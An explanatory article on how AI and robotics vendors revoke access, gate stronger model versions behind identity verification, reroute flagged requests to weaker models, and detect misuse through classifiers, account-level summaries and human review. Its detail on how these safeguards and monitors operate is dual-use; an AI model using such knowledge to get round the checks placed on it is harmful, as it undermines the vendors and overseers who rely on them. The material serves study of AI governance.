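# Withholding updates and access as a tool against misuse of deployed AI

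## What a vendor can take away after delivery

Vendors of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often keep some control over them after the customer has paid. An AI developer can close an account, a carmaker can switch off a driver-assistance feature, and a robot manufacturer can let a software licence run out. Vendors use these powers to collect unpaid bills, obey the law and act against misuse. Misuse here means any use, malicious or careless, that goes against the vendor's stated terms or the product's intended purpose.

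The practice depends on revocable access, meaning access that the vendor can end after granting it. Because AI products change a good deal after sale, a vendor can also withhold updates. Under update gating, it gives a new version only to users who meet a condition, such as a verified identity or a clean record. The withheld update may be a capability upgrade, which lets the system do more, or a safety fix, which removes a vulnerability or makes the system less dangerous without adding any ability. Withholding a safety fix can put third parties at risk, so it raises harder questions than closing an account does.

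How much a vendor can withdraw, and how quickly, depends first of all on where the software runs.

### Four kinds of deployment

A hosted model runs on the vendor's servers. Customers reach it through an account on a website or app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests and receive answers. Because no part of the model is on the customer's machine, the vendor can refuse the next request, whether from one user or from everyone.

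On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models for all users. The US government had put export controls on the models, which were then three days old, and had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals away from them. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It announced the suspension the same day, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Although the cause was a government order and not a customer's misuse, the episode suggests how quickly a host can withdraw access, and that it may have to cut off all users when it cannot tell one group from another.

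A customer who loses access to a hosted model keeps whatever the model has already produced, including any finished program that runs without further requests. Anything that needs new responses from the model stops working. If the model controls machinery, a sudden stop can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* therefore requires equipment capable of high-risk physical actions to stop or hold a safe state when the connection to its services fails.

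A connected device, such as a car or a mobile robot, carries its software on board and contacts the vendor from time to time. The vendor can send a command or an update that turns something off, or it can let an on-board licence expire. If the device was built to accept remote commands, it can lose a feature within moments while online, but an owner who keeps it offline loses nothing until an expiry date or a check in its own software takes effect. The owner keeps the hardware and often its basic functions. For example, a driver can still operate a car by hand after its maker suspends the driver-assistance feature.

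A vendor of installed software usually keeps control through a licence that expires and the customer's need for updates. PickNik's *License Monitoring*, part of the manual for a robot-control program, lists the expiry date among the values that the running program reports. What happens after that date varies by product. Kestra's *Feature disabled by license* describes workflow software that rejects calls to its paid enterprise features once the licence expires. RobotStudio, ABB's software for programming industrial robots, falls back to "basic functionality" when it has a licence problem. A user named Costelha reported that message on ABB's forum with 73 days left on the licence, and did not know the cause. Costelha could not use the usual remedy, returning the licence to the school's licence server and fetching it again, because an attack on the school's servers had disabled that server.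 Nothing in the post suggests misuse, but a licence check cannot distinguish a misuser from a customer with a technical fault.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and with a modest amount of ordinary code they make up the whole working model. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, so there is no account to close. Any licence check would be in code that the user can edit. The developer can take down its own download page, but that does not affect existing copies and does little to stop people sharing them. It can also sue over a breach of the licence if it can find the person responsible. Any filters that the developer runs on its own servers are not included in the files.

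The developer of an open-weight model can still withhold the next version, but only from everyone, by not publishing it. A company that rents out the model from its own servers can bar a customer, but the customer can then download the same files.

### The range of measures

Vendors have a graded set of measures, which the table lists roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Measure | Effect on the user | Where a vendor can apply it |
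|---|---|---|
| Warning | Access continues. The vendor may record a strike, a violation that counts towards a suspension | Anywhere the vendor can reach the user |
| Loss of one feature | The rest of the product works. In cars this includes the lockout, an automatic loss of driver assistance, usually for the rest of the trip, after the driver ignores warnings | Hosted models, connected devices, some installed software |
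| Suspension | Access ends for a fixed time and then returns | Hosted models, connected devices |
| Transfer to a weaker version | The user still gets answers, from a less capable model | Mainly hosted models |
| Refusal of new versions | The old version keeps working and ages | Hosted models, connected devices, installed software |
| Non-renewal of a licence | Some or all functions stop at the expiry date | Connected devices, installed software |
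| Ban (account termination) | The vendor closes the account or feature with no set end date | Hosted models, connected devices |

Anthropic's policy covers much of this range. If the company suspects a violation, it "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access", without having to prove the violation first. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an automated record of changes to contract terms, dates this wording to 12 November 2026 and lists "warn" and "limit", two of the milder measures, as new.

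The order in the table is only approximate. For example, transfer to a weaker version, as Anthropic does it, is milder than even a one-day suspension because it is triggered by individual requests. Small automated checks, called classifiers, read each request to Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, along with the files and search results that come with it. If they detect, say, an attempt to build malicious software, an Opus model answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the user sees a notice and the conversation stays on Opus, though the user may switch back at any time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains the reasoning for biology. The weaker model cannot give a malicious user as much help, and a legitimate biologist still gets an answer of some kind. Under the Usage Policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation,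 so this transfer works more like a filter than a penalty.

OpenAI has gone further with Codex, its programming tool. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a flagged request goes to an older model that is less capable at hacking, and that repeated flags can send all of an account's requests to that model. The rerouting lasts until the user clears the flags through a verification programme called Trusted Access or until OpenAI lifts it. For a security professional, this is close to being suspended from the work they pay to use Codex for. It does the most harm to legitimate users whom the system has wrongly flagged.

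### Three aims

A vendor may take something away to make misuse impossible, to deter it, or to limit its own liability. A measure can serve one of these aims well and do nothing for the others.

A vendor can make misuse impossible only if it has technical control over the product, and only while the user has no other way to get the same thing. A barred user may return through a new account, another person's access or altered equipment (ban evasion), or may switch to another vendor or an open-weight model (displacement). If the user switches, the vendor has stopped the misuse of its own service, but the harm may still occur.

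The threat of losing updates and access can deter misuse only if the user already knows the rule, values what they could lose, and expects the vendor to notice. Somebody who buys a robot for a single stunt has much less to lose than an inspection firm that relies on one every week, and may even welcome the publicity of a shutdown.

A contract that forbids a use and makes the customer responsible for the consequences gives the vendor more protection from liability in court, even if the vendor never learns of the misuse and could not have stopped it. Such clauses are easy to write, so their presence is weak evidence that the vendor can prevent misuse.

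### The Spot robot

The American company Boston Dynamics makes Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. It began selling Spot online in June 2020 for just under $75,000, on condition that buyers did not arm it or use it to harm or intimidate anyone. The company pursues all three aims in its terms, and we can follow how the technical side works from its public statements.

Each Spot robot needs a licence file. In the format that Boston Dynamics (2022) published for programmers, the file contains a unique number, the serial number of one robot, start and end dates, and a list of licensed features. Other software can query the robot to check whether the current licence enables a particular feature. When Boston Dynamics introduced connected licensing, it told customers that the licence is annual and that a robot on a network can fetch it. Owners who keep a robot off the internet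 can load the file by hand, according to the release notes reproduced in Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot software release version 3.1*. The company can therefore stop a robot by not renewing its licence, though the robot will keep working until the current licence expires.

At the launch, Michael Perry, the company's vice president for business development, told the Associated Press that the company could void the warranty, decline repairs and not renew the licence, which would eventually deactivate the robot (*Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions*, Daily Herald). If a buyer mounts a weapon one month into an annual licence, non-renewal would not deactivate the robot for another eleven months.

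In February 2021, MSCHF, an art collective in Brooklyn, put a paintball gun on a Spot it had bought and invited internet users to drive the robot around a gallery. Matt Rayfield, a programmer with the group, had read the documentation and thought Boston Dynamics might shut the robot down. Rayfield found that strange for something they had bought outright, but also expected a shutdown to bring "a whole second wave of press". In Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*, Perry said that nobody at Boston Dynamics could switch the robot off remotely. The company could revoke the licence for that serial number, which would cut the robot off from the server for its periodic firmware updates, and then it "won't be active anymore". Perry also called it "unclear" whether a paintball gun broke the terms at all. The event went ahead, and The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog?*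 recounts that it ended with Spot failing to work properly, though that is not evidence that Boston Dynamics disabled it.

Boston Dynamics' current contract, the *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), is much firmer. The buyer owns the hardware from delivery but only licenses the software. If the customer intentionally uses Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon, the licence ends "automatically and immediately" and the company may disable some or all of the robot's functions. The same applies to illegal or ultra-hazardous purposes and to unstructured use in the home. It also applies to non-academic work by a buyer who paid the academic price, a condition that protects the company's pricing more than the public.

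Automatic termination ends the owner's legal right to run the software at the moment of misuse, whether or not anyone at Boston Dynamics knows about it, but the robot keeps working until the company acts or the licence file expires. The clause reserves a right to disable functions but describes no mechanism, so it is not evidence that the instant switch Perry ruled out in 2021 now exists. MSCHF was easy to catch because it advertised, but the company may be slow to discover other misuse. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice*, a robot sends performance data only when it is connected, and the owner can turn that reporting off. The company receives service logs only if the owner has authorised this in advance or sends them with a request for help.

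The rest of the contract deals with liability, where the company's position is strong. Prohibited use voids the warranty and is at the customer's own risk. If the robot injures third parties through such use, the customer must cover their claims. Normally neither side can claim indirect losses from the other, but a customer who breaks the acceptable-use clause loses that protection.

Unlike buyers, customers who lease a robot never own it. After a default, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) allow the company to cancel the lease and demand all the remaining rent on ten days' written notice, and to repossess the robot without notice. Credible information that a customer intends to break an important term counts as a default, so the company can act before any misuse occurs. Repossession is the only measure here that does not depend on software, but it requires someone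 to collect the robot.

### The 2022 pledge, and a maker that mostly voids the warranty

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers (Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics) published *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, in which they promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that would reduce the risk. They exempted existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Robert Playter, then the chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios (*Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, 2022) that the company was worried about individuals' makeshift attempts to arm commercially available robots, and that the public had to be able to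 trust the technology.

The signatories did not promise to disable armed robots, and the letter provides for no monitoring or penalties. Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop* dismissed it as companies covering themselves, and argued that refusing police and military customers would have prevented more harm. Boston Dynamics disagrees about those customers, and *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* commits it to working with police forces and militaries on tasks such as bomb inspection. The criticism is fair for the letter alone but less fair to Boston Dynamics, which screens buyers before a sale (Perry turned away a haunted house that wanted Spot to frighten visitors) and has since given itself a contractual right to disable the robot.

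Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, signed the same letter but has given itself much less power to enforce it. Under Unitree's *Terms & Policies*, unauthorised modification voids the warranty. A separate disclaimer for its robot dogs has users promise not to use them for military purposes that endanger national security, and to bear the consequences of their own actions. Neither document provides for disabling a robot that someone has armed. These terms protect Unitree from repair bills and some lawsuits, but someone who wants to mount a weapon on the robot can ignore them. Smith (2022), in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponise its mechanical humans or dogs*, reported that a robot dog with a grenade launcher, apparently a modified Unitree product, had appeared at a Russian arms fair. In May 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a US congressional body that studies the Chinese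 Communist Party, published a letter alleging that Unitree links China's civilian and military technology. The allegation concerns the company's role in state policy and does not establish that Unitree broke the pledge.

The same disclaimer contains one threat to withhold functions, which is that users under trade sanctions or similar legal restrictions may be unable to register the product or use its features. Unitree therefore seems able to refuse service, at least at registration, but its terms tie that refusal to sanctions law, not to weapons.

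## Deciding who gets the stronger version

Unitree can refuse to register a customer before that customer has done anything wrong. Updates can likewise be withheld before any misuse, so nobody has to establish that misuse took place. Tesla once judged customers on their behaviour by requiring a good driving record, while Anthropic and OpenAI now ask mainly who the applicant is and what they do for a living.

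### Tesla's driving score

In September 2021, many Tesla owners had paid for Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance package that needs an attentive driver despite its name, but only a small group of testers had the version that could steer through city streets. To qualify for that version, the others had to request it with a button in the car and let Tesla score their driving over at least seven days and 100 miles. The score ran from 0 to 100 and combined five measures: forward-collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and forced shutdowns of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, after ignored warnings.

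That October, Tesla admitted about a thousand owners, all with a perfect score of 100. It lowered the threshold in steps, reaching 80 by September 2022. Two months later, it opened the test version to any buyer in North America who asked for it.

Owners adapted quickly. Some drove more gently, but others reported running amber lights to avoid braking hard, or going out late at night to collect easy miles on empty roads. Zachary Kirkhorn, then Tesla's finance chief, told investors in October 2021 that owners using the score were 30% less likely to have a collision than other owners. Those using it had volunteered and were competing for access to the software, so the figure may partly reflect the kind of driver who signed up. It also doesn't cover how they drove once they had the software.

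Tesla's score was a poor test of whether drivers would keep watching the road. Inattention is the main danger with driver assistance, but four of the score's five measures concerned driving by hand. Tesla gave no detailed reason for dropping the requirement. Most likely, it had used the score to ration an unfinished product and no longer wanted to.

### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is available to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that work in those two fields can apply for Mythos, which costs the same.

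Anthropic began with a limited release, giving Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in April 2026 under a scheme called Project Glasswing, which it describes in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). At the time, the company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. It released Fable 5 for general use less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

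Most users lose little by having Fable instead of Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. For hacking, the company gives only Mythos's scores, such as 89.6% on a test called CVE Rediscovery, so readers can't tell how much Fable users lose there. Opus 5.5, a less capable model, scored 81.3% on the same test with its safeguards off.

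Security professionals apply for the stronger version through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. All three reduce the safeguards on recent Opus and Sonnet models as well as on Mythos. The procedure is as follows:

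1. An administrator applies once for the whole organisation, giving its legal name, address and registration number. The administrator shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying as an individual needs only the ID and the selfie.
2. The applicant describes the security work and attests to certain precautions. For Defense Access these are multi-factor authentication and replacing, at least every seven days, the keys that programs use to log in. The rules tighten on 15 December 2026, when Anthropic stops allowing long-lived keys.
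3. Applicants for Red Team Access attest to further controls, including background checks, and supply evidence of their work. A testing firm can offer an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. An in-house team has to prove that its employer runs a security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
4. Anthropic decides. It aims to take two days over Defense Access and two weeks over Red Team Access, though high demand has made the latter slower. It reviews every Specialized application together with the US government and sets no target.
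5. On most business accounts, an administrator then switches the access on for particular staff. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25.

No tier of approval permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Customers can also be removed for using the programme to serve clients without separate approval. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its seat limit, it loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

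Anthropic can turn down applicants for reasons unrelated to their conduct. An earlier October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed as reasons the legal environment where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass the capabilities on.

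Researchers in biology and chemistry had to wait longer for Mythos. In August 2026 Anthropic still limited them to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on an access programme. By November they could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI is more selective in this field. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, only select institutions that have service agreements with the company can get its less restricted version.

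### OpenAI's trusted access

In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, partly for developers whose legitimate work its new safeguards might interrupt. By April the company was shifting from restricting what its models could do to verifying who used them, and it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

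OpenAI used a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, to illustrate what verification gives users access to. When an ordinary user asks GPT-5.5 for code that exploits the flaw, the system flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk, or the model declines and offers a tool that detects vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the same model writes the attack code and a vulnerable server to test it on.

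The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. The table compares the two companies' tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, including malware analysis and checking flaws |
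| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults applying for themselves | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models too, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

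Blue users can still run the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. Red users need a further approval to run GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* classifies GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity and GPT-5.6 Cyber as High under the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous capabilities.

An individual can lose access to Daybreak through poor account security alone. OpenAI requires a paid plan, its Advanced Account Security setting and at least one physical security key, and gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. Someone who turns the setting off can lose approval, and turning it back on does not restore the approval. They must verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI also removed some individuals' Blue access because of a fault in its verification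 process. It apologised but made them reapply under its current rules.

OpenAI can also cut off API access to the cyber models, at least temporarily, in response to suspicious activity. If a developer gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation.

### Proof of identity

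OpenAI requires some customers to verify their identity even if they aren't seeking hacking capabilities. In April 2025 it introduced a Verified Organization status for developers who wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Singh reported in Business Standard that verification required a government ID, that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, and that OpenAI presented the measure as a way to reduce unsafe use.

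OpenAI has since widened the check. Under its *API Organization Verification*, it may ask for proof of identity, proof of the business, or both, before giving access to certain products, features or models. A business may have to provide its registration number, tax identifier and official documents. A person must show an original, physical ID from a supported country. OpenAI accepts passports, residence permits and employment authorisation cards, but not scans, student cards or digital driving licences. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify several may lead to a block.

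Applicants who fail keep the access they already had. OpenAI does not explain individual decisions, and its staff cannot override them. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a more forgiving process, in which users can make several attempts and then ask for help. An outside company, Persona, holds the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic can consult them on Persona's systems to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on them.

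### Answers from a weaker model

Flagged requests from users without special approval may go to a less capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI now usually tell the user when this happens, and both made their notices clearer during 2026.

Fable 5.2 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic labels each rerouted answer with the model that wrote it. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Anthropic charges for requests that a biology safeguard blocks before any answer appears, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, but it does not charge when a cybersecurity safeguard blocks a request at that stage. Anthropic has also extended automatic switching to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

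When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, users were not told when a safeguard had affected answers to certain requests about building advanced language models. They were also not told when this happened because of suspected distillation, in which someone uses a large model's outputs to train another. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised within days, admitted to "the wrong trade-off" and made the fallback visible. Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for would-be copiers to learn which requests the filter catches, but honest researchers who do not know that it has changed an answer may draw false conclusions about the model's abilities.

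A vendor's notices can also fail to reach the user. Developers who reach Fable through the API must set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user of the programming tool Cursor suspected that Opus was answering some requests in place of Fable. The reply on Cursor's forum confirmed that this could happen, even partway through an answer, and that Cursor had no separate indicator for it.

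Codex rerouted flagged requests to GPT-5.2 in early 2026. *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026) added a warning to Codex on 16 February. It appears when the server reports a different model from the one the user requested, and it points the user to Trusted Access. OpenAI still lists a message about rerouting to a fallback model among those Daybreak customers may see.

Starting with GPT-5.6, when Codex holds a risky request for an additional automated check, OpenAI lets the user wait or retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. The company promises not to use this control to switch models without telling the user. If an account makes many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily check everything the account sends to the stronger GPT-5.6 models, including requests unrelated to hacking or biology. OpenAI says a notice does not by itself mean it has found a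 violation.

### What gating prevents

Gating has a clear advantage over penalties when a single use could do great harm. A vendor that waits for evidence of misuse may get it only after an attack, and closing the attacker's account then does nothing for the victims. Withholding the stronger version at least keeps the vendor from contributing that model's full abilities to the attack. This argument applies much more to a model that can find serious software flaws than to one whose worst likely misuse is writing rude emails.

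The argument also works better for capability upgrades than for safety fixes. Someone who cannot get Mythos 5.2 can still use Fable 5.2 with current safeguards and is no worse protected than before, whereas refusing someone a safety fix leaves them less protected.

A vendor can turn down a doubtful applicant without accusing them of anything, but this also leaves the applicant with no accusation to answer. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-standing customer complained that the company had accepted their ID but refused them its advanced models, and would neither explain nor allow another attempt. In the post's title, the customer asked why customers are "Being Treated Like Suspects". Another applicant, in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, blamed a language mismatch in the software that read their documents, and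 was told that support could not reset the check. These individual complaints do not show how often mistakes happen, but OpenAI's current rules still do not allow a manual override.

### Who is shut out

Neither company normally gives its offensive tier to individuals, so a lone penetration tester would usually be refused, however good their work. A small firm without accreditation may still qualify with Anthropic, but it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A firm founded six months ago with one expert tester would be too new and have too few testers.

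A public reputation seems to help applicants get the stronger version. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, described a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and was approved within three hours of applying. The newsletter concluded from the early approvals that the company looks for public work under a known name, such as conference talks and published discoveries. Such work is sensible evidence of good faith, but beginners have not had time to produce it, and stronger tools would help them do so.

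OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and people whose country's ID it does not support cannot pass the identity check. Some people have acceptable ID but do not want to hand it over. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, written by a developer, objects to giving biometric data to an outside company that might go bankrupt or suffer a breach, and points out that the original 90-day rule penalised anyone who administered several organisations.

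The vendors have replies to much of this. Anthropic points out that ordinary users can review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts without joining any programme. It accepts independent researchers and bug-bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, into Defense Access. An organisation that applies for a higher tier gets access to any lower tier it qualifies for while it waits. OpenAI has said it wants its tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse".

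Another reply is to offer the model's results without giving access to the model. In August 2026 Anthropic put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its own security product, and announced that partners' tools would follow. An approved security firm can also apply to run the model for a client and deliver reports that its staff have checked, so the client never prompts the model. A small company can then have its code examined without qualifying for access. This helps independent researchers much less, because they need to direct the work themselves.

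### Verified users who misuse the model

IDs and certificates show who people are and what they can do, but not what they will do next. An employee with a spotless record may attack a former employer. Someone may also steal or buy a verified account, which is one reason the vendors require short-lived keys and hardware security keys.

Both companies therefore keep monitoring approved users. Anthropic requires participants, with exceptions for some organisations, to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI can still block, slow or reroute an approved customer's requests. These controls can also hinder honest professionals. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still stop work that a participant's tier allows, so a penetration tester can complete the application and still be refused the same request.

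Verification makes monitoring more useful, because a vendor that knows who its high-risk users are has fewer people to watch closely. It can also make a ban harder to escape, since a person who has used their one ID check cannot easily pass it again for a second account.

That advantage shrinks when the verified party is a company with thousands of customers. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such companies give each end user a stable identifier, and it asks them to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI avoids this problem for Daybreak by forbidding approved organisations to extend their access to customers. Anthropic allows some services and products for clients, but it approves each one separately and does not yet accept any that let the client prompt the model.

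## Establishing that misuse has occurred

Any customer with access, approved or not, can misuse it, and the vendor has to work out from its own records whether that has happened. Companies that run AI models usually start with an automated alarm about a single request, then review the rest of the account, and finally make a decision about the person behind it. They need better evidence at each step, because an honest user may lose a few minutes to a blocked answer but may lose their work if their account is closed.

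### From a signal to a decision

Anthropic screens requests to its models with several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude that looks for one kind of violation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier flags a request, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer away from, for example, spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer altogether.

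Anthropic also compares hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. A match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score, since someone has already identified the image. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. OpenAI used both methods in 2024, and a human moderator reviewed what its classifiers had found before the company reported it.

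Some signs of misuse come from other users' reports. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers parts of Claude.ai from May to December 2025, lists user reports alongside the company's own detection. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, its reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one reported, and sometimes find none and close the report. Reports work best for things other people can see, such as a shared conversation or a customised chatbot in OpenAI's public store. Other users can't see a private chat, so the vendor must find misuse there itself.

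Single requests are often ambiguous. Anthropic ran into this in October 2024, when it first let Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how the company began to look at whole accounts:

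1. A model condenses each exchange, however long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text). The summary records what the user seemed to want and any effect in the real world.
2. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It grades the possible harm and cites particular exchanges.
3. A member of staff reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.
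4. If the reviewer confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

The random sample is a sensible precaution, because a model searching for harm will tend to cite the exchanges that look worst. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and parts for explosives, which were not on its list of harms. Excluding testers' activity, the worst behaviour the team had found by February 2025 was a small amount of advertising spam.

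Investigators also look for links between accounts, and much of this evidence comes from outside the service. Anthropic compares suspicious accounts with typical patterns of use, to find sudden spikes in activity for example, and checks its records against published research on hacking groups. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), on phishing, describes banning a cluster of accounts whose activity overlapped with two groups that security firms were already tracking. At least one account used an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In OpenAI's other *Cyber Operation* report from that month, the users had exposed themselves by posting evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. Such links can be persuasive, but a vendor sees only part of an attacker's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers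 rarely stay on one platform and may use several companies' models.

Either a person or software may make the final decision. In 2024, human agents at OpenAI usually judged individual violations. An automated system then counted each account's violations, sent warnings, and could disable a service or close the account after repeated misuse. Anthropic describes using both automated systems and human review, but doesn't specify which bans a person must approve. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, for breaking any of its terms, including its rules on supported countries. If a person spent five minutes on each ban, the company would need more than 600 reviewers working full days, every day. Software therefore probably decides most of them.

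Reviewers may also have to consider whether to tell the police. OpenAI's staff considered this in 2025 over the account of a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

### Cars and text services

A carmaker has an easier task in one respect, because sensors can measure fairly directly whether the driver is holding the wheel and watching the road. A steering sensor registers the force of the driver's hands, and a cabin camera can follow the head and eyes. Some drivers hang a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand, but a weight tends to pull more steadily than a hand does, and a camera may detect the weight or the driver looking away from the road.

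The measurements are sometimes wrong. A light grip on a straight road can register as no grip, and dark glasses can hide the driver's eyes. But the rule concerns what the driver is physically doing, so the carmaker does not need to know why. A driver who looks down to read a message needs the same warning as one who turns round to comfort a child.

The provider of a text service has the user's words and files, the times of use, and some details about the account. Many of its rules depend on what the user does with an answer, but it usually has no record of that. A novelist, a historian and a would-be poisoner may all ask about the same toxin. Code that exploits a software flaw looks the same whether it is for a penetration tester or a thief, and the thief can claim to be a tester.

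Users occasionally state their purpose outright. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running a covert social media campaign who asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports. The reports set out their objectives, including creating credible, long-lasting accounts, and showed what they knew about how platforms detect fakes. More often, a vendor has to infer intent from a pattern of requests, and somebody with an unusual but lawful job may produce the same pattern.

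### How often a flag is right

Because misuse is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false flags. Suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which are used for misuse. A detector flags 95% of those accounts and 1% of the rest. Human reviewers then check every flagged account, upholding 90% of the correct flags and clearing 95% of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Misusers | Legitimate users | Misusers as a share of the total |
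|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Accounts that the detector flags | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Accounts that reviewers uphold | 855 | about 500 | 63% |

The detector makes more than ten wrong flags for every correct one because legitimate users so outnumber misusers that 1% of them is more people than 95% of the misusers. Review clears most of the wrongly flagged accounts, but over a third of those that remain flagged still belong to legitimate users. In total, 145 misusers escape, 50 because the detector missed them and 95 because reviewers cleared them.

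The share of flags that are right is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f), where b is the proportion of accounts that misuse the service (the base rate), d is the proportion of misusers that the detector catches, and f is the proportion of legitimate users that it wrongly flags. This share depends heavily on the base rate. If one account in 100 misused the service instead of one in 1,000, 49% of the same detector's flags would be right, and the same review would raise that to about 95%. To reach 95% at the original base rate without review, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate user in 20,000.

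Vendors publish few of the numbers that an outsider would need to do this calculation for a real service. The overview of Anthropic's EU report describes its methods but gives no error rates. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and error, which describes regular expert reviews of its agents' performance but gives no rate for wrongful terminations. It also reports that a new moderation model scored 42% better than its predecessor on an internal test, but readers cannot work out from a relative improvement how often the model is wrong.

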